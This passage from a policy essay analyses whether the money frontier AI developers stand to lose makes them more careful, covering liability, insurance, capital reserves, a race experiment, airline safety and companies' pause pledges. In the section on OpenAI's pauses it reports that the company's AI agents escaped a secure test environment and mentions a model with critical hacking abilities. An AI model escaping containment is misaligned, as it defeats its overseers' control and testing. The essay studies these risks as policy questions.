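The closest parallel so far to a suspended bank charter is the Commerce Department's export controls barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which kept those models offline from June 12 to July 1, 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second. At the second-quarter rate, the whole company would take in about $2.4 billion in 19 days, which is a rough upper limit on the lost sales. The actual loss was probably much smaller because only two models were offline, but even $2.4 billion is less than 0.3 percent of the roughly $870 billion that depends on Anthropic staying in business. The company's growth in the third quarter also suggests that most customers stayed or came back.

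The cost of a suspension would probably rise faster than its length. Customers can put up with 19 days without a model, perhaps by using an older one, but in six months many would rebuild their products around a competitor's. The episode is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a long suspension. It does make the threat of a long suspension more credible, since investors now know that the government is able and willing to act within days.

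That threat can make a developer careful only if being careful lets it avoid the penalty. A bank can usually avoid closure by making sound loans. But an export control is a national security measure, which the government can impose without showing that a model has harmed anyone. More testing might not have changed an order about who could use the models. A risk of closure that a company cannot reduce lowers its franchise value without rewarding caution, just as the risk of a rival's accident does.

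The government also has a reason to keep such suspensions short. Trout observes that administrations of both American parties increasingly treat frontier AI as critical to national security and the economy. A bank supervisor can close one bank and expect others to take over its customers, but closing one of the few leading AI developers would remove a large part of the country's AI capacity, which the government might want to use itself.

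### Whether developers could pay

Even if courts did award large damages, a developer might not be able to pay them. Trout considers a $20 billion bill, which some companies could have paid and others could not.

Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so Trout thinks it extremely unlikely that any of them would be unable to pay such a bill. Many start-ups plausibly could not have paid it. Most of their value lay in algorithms, brand and know-how, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and in employees, who can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. If a start-up went bankrupt, its victims would probably recover only part of their losses.

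Trout could not settle the question for OpenAI. He thought its backers might respond to a disaster by putting in more money or by trying to get out, and that a rush to sell could bankrupt the company. He considered xAI safer because it had the backing of Elon Musk, the world's richest person, and controlled a large supercomputer. All these judgments date from mid-2025. Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem, since his earlier work had treated it as the main one.

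OpenAI is worth much more now, but it also has much larger obligations. Deutscher cites a July report that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers. OpenAI may be able to cancel some of these commitments, and others will bring in revenue. But if a disaster drove customers away, suppliers and victims could compete for the same money.

The $20 billion figure also leaves out the disasters that experts fear most, because Trout chose it as an amount that insurers could cover, not as a likely amount of harm. Damages of $500 billion would probably exceed the net assets of even the largest technology companies, and no company could pay $5 trillion. Almost every developer can therefore be judgment-proof in such a disaster even if it could pay for the harms that insurers would cover.

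A company that can pay for the harm it causes may still have too little financial reason to be careful. If it can easily afford $20 billion, it will compensate its victims, which is valuable in itself. But a 1 percent chance of a $20 billion bill costs its owners an expected $0.2 billion, far less than the $2 billion the developer in the example gains from an early release.

### Making developers liable for more

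The most direct way to raise owners' losses is to award more damages, but this has a limited effect if courts often cannot connect the harm to the developer. In the earlier example, investigators had a 50 percent chance of tracing the harm to the model, and if they did, there was a 50 percent chance that somebody would hold the developer responsible. Even if courts took the entire $500 billion company whenever both happened, the owners' expected loss from causing the harm would be $125 billion.

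| Chance of holding the developer responsible | Owners' expected loss from releasing early | Decision, with $2 billion to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.25 billion | Release |
| 40% | $2 billion | Indifferent |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | Wait |

With a 25 percent chance of being held responsible, no award is large enough to make the owners wait, because they cannot lose more than the company. Better tracing would make them wait by raising that chance, and so would strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove that the developer was at fault. If strict liability led courts to hold the developer responsible whenever investigators traced the harm, the chance would rise from 25 to 50 percent.

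These figures also suggest that the records Hugging Face asked for could matter more than the computing power. Detailed records of AI agents' actions make harm easier to trace, so requiring developers to keep them would raise the expected cost of every future incident. Developers would also gain more from hiding or destroying evidence, so the penalty for doing that would have to be severe.

### Compulsory insurance

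Developers already carry some insurance. Trout reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI problems seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations, although some insurers are starting to exclude AI. The same policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout on each claim. These exclusions and caps leave the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

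Trout would require developers to insure against catastrophes and leave routine accidents to the market. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a single specialized insurer. With several insurers, a developer might choose the one that scrutinized it least. A single insurer would also have more reason to pay for safety research, since it would keep most of the savings from fewer accidents. Because the developers would elect its board, each would have some say over how carefully the others behaved. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement by setting up its own insurance company, which would leave the developer bearing its own risk.

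Insurance can make owners more or less careful, depending on who pays first. If the insurer covers all but a small part of a $20 billion bill, the owners lose much less when harm occurs, and only a premium that rises with risk can restore their reason for caution. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes instead that insurance pay only after the company has used up its own assets. The owners would then lose as much as they would without insurance, and the insurance would protect victims who would otherwise go unpaid.

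A flat premium would repeat the original mistake of deposit insurance by lowering every developer's profits without rewarding those that test well. It could also make start-ups less cautious, because more of them would be in the position Evans and Gilpatric describe, where poor profits are the main danger.

For harms too large for commercial insurers, Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could provide the insurance and charge developers for it, in effect taxing them for the danger they create. The charge for an early release with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in harm would be $50 billion, which no developer would pay for a gain of $2 billion. But if the chance were 0.01 percent, the right charge would be $0.5 billion, and releasing early could be worthwhile. The scheme depends almost entirely on estimating the chance of harm, which nobody can yet measure with much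 confidence.

### Would a capital requirement backfire?

Developers could also be required to set money aside in advance, as banks are. Hellmann and colleagues found that such a requirement puts owners' money at risk but also lowers franchise value, and that the second effect can be stronger. A developer would face the same two effects, but their relative size would depend on the forfeiture share.

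Suppose the developer that earns $25 billion a year must keep a reserve of $100 billion in government bonds, and loses all of it if it causes serious harm. Its owners discount its earnings at 5 percent, the return they could get elsewhere, while the bonds pay 3 percent. Holding the reserve therefore costs them $2 billion a year.

| | Franchise value | Owners' loss after serious harm, forfeiture share 100% | Owners' loss, forfeiture share 10% |
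|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | $500 billion | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Reserve, owners could earn 5% elsewhere | $460 billion | $560 billion | $146 billion |
| Reserve, owners could earn 12% elsewhere | $320 billion | $420 billion | $132 billion |

If harm always destroys the business and capital is expensive, the reserve gives the owners less reason to prevent a disaster, because they would lose $420 billion instead of $500 billion. But if they would lose only 10 percent of the franchise, the reserve more than doubles their loss, even when capital is expensive. The decline in franchise value barely reduces that loss, because the owners would keep most of the franchise after a disaster.

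A capital requirement is therefore least likely to backfire where franchise value restrains a developer least. This holds even if courts can seize the reserve only a quarter of the time. With a forfeiture share of 10 percent, the owners would still expect to lose $57 billion in the expensive case, compared with $50 billion without a reserve.

The reserve would have to be very large to change the decision in the example. At a 1 percent chance of harm and a forfeiture share of 10 percent, the owners would need to set aside about $156 billion to make a $2 billion gain no longer worthwhile, assuming they could earn 5 percent elsewhere. That is more than Anthropic's $131 billion in cash, most of which it presumably plans to spend. The result is consistent with Trout's doubt that much smaller cash requirements would change developers' behavior.

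A smaller reserve might still help if it rose with the danger of each model, as bank capital rises with the riskiness of loans. A developer could then save money immediately by making a model safer. But the danger would be hard to measure. New AI models have no record comparable to the decades of data that bank supervisors have on mortgage defaults, and developers would have a strong interest in making dangerous models look safe.

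Capital rules would also affect how many developers compete. In the earlier prize example, a $1 trillion market supported twenty contenders when competing cost $50 billion. A $100 billion reserve, at the lower cost of capital, is equivalent to spending another $40 billion up front, so the same market would support about eleven contenders, each with a 9 percent chance of winning instead of 5 percent. The requirement would lower a developer's value if its competitors stayed the same, but it could raise the value of the remaining developers by keeping others out. They would then have more to lose by dropping out of the race, and the government would have more reason to rescue them.

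## Have developers with more to lose been more careful?

Damages, insurance and reserves can restrain a developer only if people who stand to lose more take fewer risks. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on AI companies. The nearest evidence comes from an online game about an AI race and from airlines' safety records. Developers' own conduct also provides some evidence, but much else changed while their valuations rose, so the effect of having more to lose is hard to isolate.

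### A race for a two-pound prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

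Whoever had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a unit or two each round, with more for playing Unsafe. Only players who won or tied risked losing all their earnings from the race. The risk was zero if they had always played Safe, half the maximum if they had played Unsafe half the time, and highest if they had always played Unsafe.

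Each group faced a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A higher maximum increases the expected private loss from recklessness, much as a more valuable franchise would. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60.

The table shows how often the 338 players analyzed, in 172 pairs, chose Unsafe from the second round onward. The last three columns give a player's expected earnings under the game's rules in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

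| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Players facing 60 and 90 percent behaved almost identically. Those facing 10 percent chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but this comparison is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference is not statistically significant in a regression that accounts for players' backgrounds.

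The last column may explain why the size of the risk mattered so little. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move turns a tie into a win and adds at least 40 units, at a risk of 10 percent or less. Two players who both play Unsafe throughout at the highest risk earn 7 each instead of 59, but a player who stays Safe against such a rival earns only 5. A smaller prize might have made players more responsive to risk, but the experiment kept the prize constant.

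The rival's previous move predicted behavior better. In the fullest analyses, a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would choose Unsafe about 65 percent of the time after the rival did. In another analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs that settled into a reckless pattern early on.

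The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has weaker support. After both players chose Safe in a round, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those in the lead more likely to choose it again.

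A game like this can show that a large, clearly stated private loss does not automatically make people careful when a rival is racing them, but it can't show how a company would behave. A frontier developer has a board, lawyers and engineers who may object, and it is risking far more than £2. It also has a business to lose even before anyone wins the race, whereas players who lost the race risked nothing. Nobody outside the game could get hurt, and players knew the exact odds, which no developer knows.

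### When the victims are passengers

Airlines provide a test with real companies. In a 1990 study of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, the economist Nancy Rose found that lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, particularly at smaller airlines. *Fear of Flying?*, her 1992 survey, reports that flying continued to get safer after the United States stopped regulating fares and routes in 1978, even though competition increased. Better aircraft and air traffic control probably helped.

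Later studies suggest that the link between profits and safety is more complicated. Gregory Noronha and Vijay Singal reported in 2004 that airlines with stronger credit ratings had fewer mishaps. But in *Perils and Profits*, a 2013 study of American airlines, Peter Madsen found that accidents and lesser incidents were most likely at airlines close to their profit targets. An airline just short of its target may be able to reach it by cutting maintenance or training, while one far below cannot.

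Even a clear link between profits and safety would not show that franchise value was the cause. An airline short of cash may skimp on maintenance because it can't afford the work, however much its owners have to lose. This explanation would apply to a struggling AI start-up, but not to one that has just raised billions of dollars.

Airlines also have stronger reasons for care than AI developers do. A crash kills the airline's own customers and crew and destroys an expensive aircraft, and investigators know whose plane it was. But Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman estimated in 1988 that a serious accident cost an airline's shareholders only about 1 percent of the value of their shares on average. If investors lose so little when a company's product kills its customers, they might lose even less when it harms strangers. Government safety rules limit how far any airline can cut corners,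 which may be one reason flying is so safe even though shareholders lose little from a crash.

### Grades and profits

The broadest comparison of AI developers' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI and helped fund the race experiment. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence available by June 3, 2026. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3 (A+).

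The profit column gives the parent company's figure where there is one. The figures cover different periods and are only a rough guide.

| Developer | Score | Grade | Previous grade, December 2025 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | About $1.8 billion (adjusted operating profit, third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Projected loss of up to $14 billion in 2026 |
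| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | About $132 billion in 2025 (Alphabet) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | About $60 billion in 2025 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Loss-making |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | About $18 billion in the year to March 2025 (Alibaba) |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Loss-making before SpaceX bought it in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | Not published |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | Not published |

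High profits do not guarantee a good grade. Meta could pay for almost any amount of testing and still got a D+. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta's grade in the previous edition was among the worst. Meta has since published a more detailed safety framework, which probably explains the improvement better than any change in what it had to lose.

A company's profit is a poor measure of how much it could lose from an AI accident. Alphabet and Meta make most of their money from advertising, and people would probably keep using Google Search and Instagram after a disaster caused by an AI model. A diversified company may therefore lose a smaller share of its value than one that sells little besides AI.

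Company valuations fit the franchise-value argument better. Anthropic and OpenAI are the most valuable companies devoted mainly to AI, and they have the two highest grades. Mistral, which investors valued at about $14 billion in September 2025, has the lowest. The pattern is loose, though, because xAI also received a failing grade even though it was valued at $250 billion when SpaceX bought it.

Valuable companies might also get better grades for other reasons. They can afford more evaluators and longer reports, and 10 of the index's 37 indicators cover information sharing. Anthropic's founders set out to build a safety-focused company before it had any franchise to protect, so its high grade may reflect who runs it. If business customers prefer careful developers, safety could also be raising their valuations.

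Comparing each company with itself over time removes some of these differences, but the results are less favorable to the argument. OpenAI's valuation rose between the two editions while its grade fell from C+ to C. Anthropic also became much more valuable, but its grade stayed the same. The reviewers could have become stricter as models became more dangerous, so a company might have improved somewhat without its grade rising. In the category that covers catastrophic risks, no company scored above D+.

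### Promises to stop

Grades summarize many practices. A promise to pause measures restraint more directly, because a developer that keeps it gives up revenue. The table shows each company's approximate value, at its latest funding round or on the stock market, alongside changes in these promises and later steps toward slowing down.

| Date | What happened | Company's value |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safety measures fall behind its models | $4 billion |
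| April 2025 | OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | $300 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause unilaterally | $380 billion |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | $850 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive proposes legal limits on all leading developers | $1 trillion |

OpenAI added its clause to the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for and the safeguards they require. As conditions for using the clause, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

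This makes some sense, because holding back a model prevents less harm if criminals can already use a similar one. But OpenAI also loses more by waiting once a rival has released its model, so the clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when competition makes that most tempting. If several developers adopt the same rule, each can be a little more careful than the one before it while standards fall across the industry.

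Anthropic gave a similar reason for its decision in February, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. According to Time magazine, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition resembles the earlier argument that a leader gains less from rushing than a challenger does. It also means that a close race could release Anthropic from the promise, however valuable the company had become.

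The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Some companies cited competitors as the reason. The reviewers accused the industry of moving the goalposts and urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now planned to release systems even if they were demonstrably unsafe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the voluntary system appeared to be weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

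Over the same period, companies wrote more about how they would manage risk but promised less about when they would stop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Companies give up more by keeping a promise to stop than by keeping their other commitments, so competition should put that promise under the most pressure.

### OpenAI's pauses

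Weaker promises do not necessarily lead to less careful behavior. In August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company slowed work on the model and stopped internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

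Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its test environments and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would need shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime," according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

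This is probably the best example on record of a valuable developer choosing to slow down. OpenAI had more to lose than ever, and no rival had agreed to stop with it. However, its own framework required it to slow work on Astra, so that earlier written commitment may partly explain the decision. The pauses also came after the Hugging Face break-in, which gave OpenAI a reason to raise its estimates of both the danger and the possible cost to its business.

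The pauses may also have meant giving up relatively little. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11, OpenAI had launched Astra and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it lacked the computing power to meet high demand. A company that cannot serve all its customers gives up less by delaying its next model. Siddiqui adds that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, but that agreeing on one might be difficult.

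OpenAI's first pause did not solve the problem, and it paused training again in late September because its agents had escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. Owners who fear a loss may approve a pause, but they still depend on engineers who know how to use it.

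### Asking for limits on everyone

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further in asking governments to slow the whole industry. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise but very slow walking tree. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

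In November, Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

OpenAI followed on November 30 with its own proposal for shared standards, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that safeguards would have to be in place before each step up in capability. Altman and Brockman still maintain that commercial competition drives progress.

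These requests make sense for companies that have much to lose but don't trust their rivals to slow down. A law that bound every developer would solve the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can get stuck racing even though both would be worth more if they slowed down. On this view, Anthropic could sincerely want a slowdown while refusing to slow down alone.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Banking history gives this suspicion some support, since legal barriers to competition created much of the old banks' franchise value. A company can therefore ask for regulation to protect its franchise as well as to prevent harm.

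A rule's details give some indication of which motive it would serve. A mandatory wait before using a much stronger model would mainly affect the leaders, because only they have such models. The cost of audits and licenses would burden small challengers more than leaders. Amodei's plan includes both kinds of requirement, although it targets frontier labs and would presumably spare most start-ups.

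Proposals now in Congress would test the companies' sincerity. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. A developer would stand to lose more by supporting a bill like this in detail, including the parts that would delay its own products, than by calling for a general slowdown.

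Critics of Anthropic judge it by what it is building. On November 18, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision on pauses. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

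Another signer, Max Tegmark, leads the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. His signature is consistent with that ranking because the best grade was only a C+. A developer can be more careful than its competitors and still take risks that outsiders would reject.

### Why the record cannot settle it

Competition among developers became fiercer as their valuations rose, so their weakened promises do not show that a valuable franchise fails to restrain them or makes them reckless. Suppose an early release has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm, after which the developer would lose half its franchise value. The expected loss is 0.5 percent of franchise value, so a developer that expected to lose more than that to competitors by waiting would still have a financial reason to release early.

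| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Franchise value | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Owners' expected loss from releasing early | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Gain from releasing early | $0.8 billion | $6 billion |
| Decision | Wait | Release |

The larger franchise still restrains the developer. It would now wait if the gain were $4 billion, whereas with the old franchise it would have released for anything above $1 billion. It released this time because the gain had grown enough to outweigh even the larger franchise. An observer who sees only the valuation and the decision would notice only that the developer became less careful as it became more valuable.

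OpenAI's pauses are ambiguous in the opposite way. Its higher valuation may have made it more cautious, but the break-in and Astra's hacking abilities would have been reasons to pause even at a much lower valuation. A developer's estimate of the danger changes with each new model, and outsiders cannot easily observe either that estimate or the gain from an early release.

More data of the same kind would not help much, because the same events tend to change both what developers have to lose and their other reasons for caution or haste. When a new model shows that AI can do more valuable work, investors raise their estimates of what leading developers are worth. The new model also increases the reward for releasing the next one first, gives rivals a reason to raise more money, and may make an accident more harmful. The prize objection adds to this problem, since a large enough market can itself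 attract competitors that put a developer at a disadvantage if it waits.

Banking researchers could sometimes get around this problem by using events such as the 6,000-person rule and the Texas property crash. A similar test for AI would need an event that changed one developer's franchise value without changing its rivals' position or the danger of its models.

The June order against two Anthropic models comes closest, but it lasted only 19 days. It also gave rivals a chance to win Anthropic's customers and showed every developer what the government could do. Even a longer event without these complications would leave researchers with very few companies to compare. The index covers nine, and only eight have grades from both of the latest editions.
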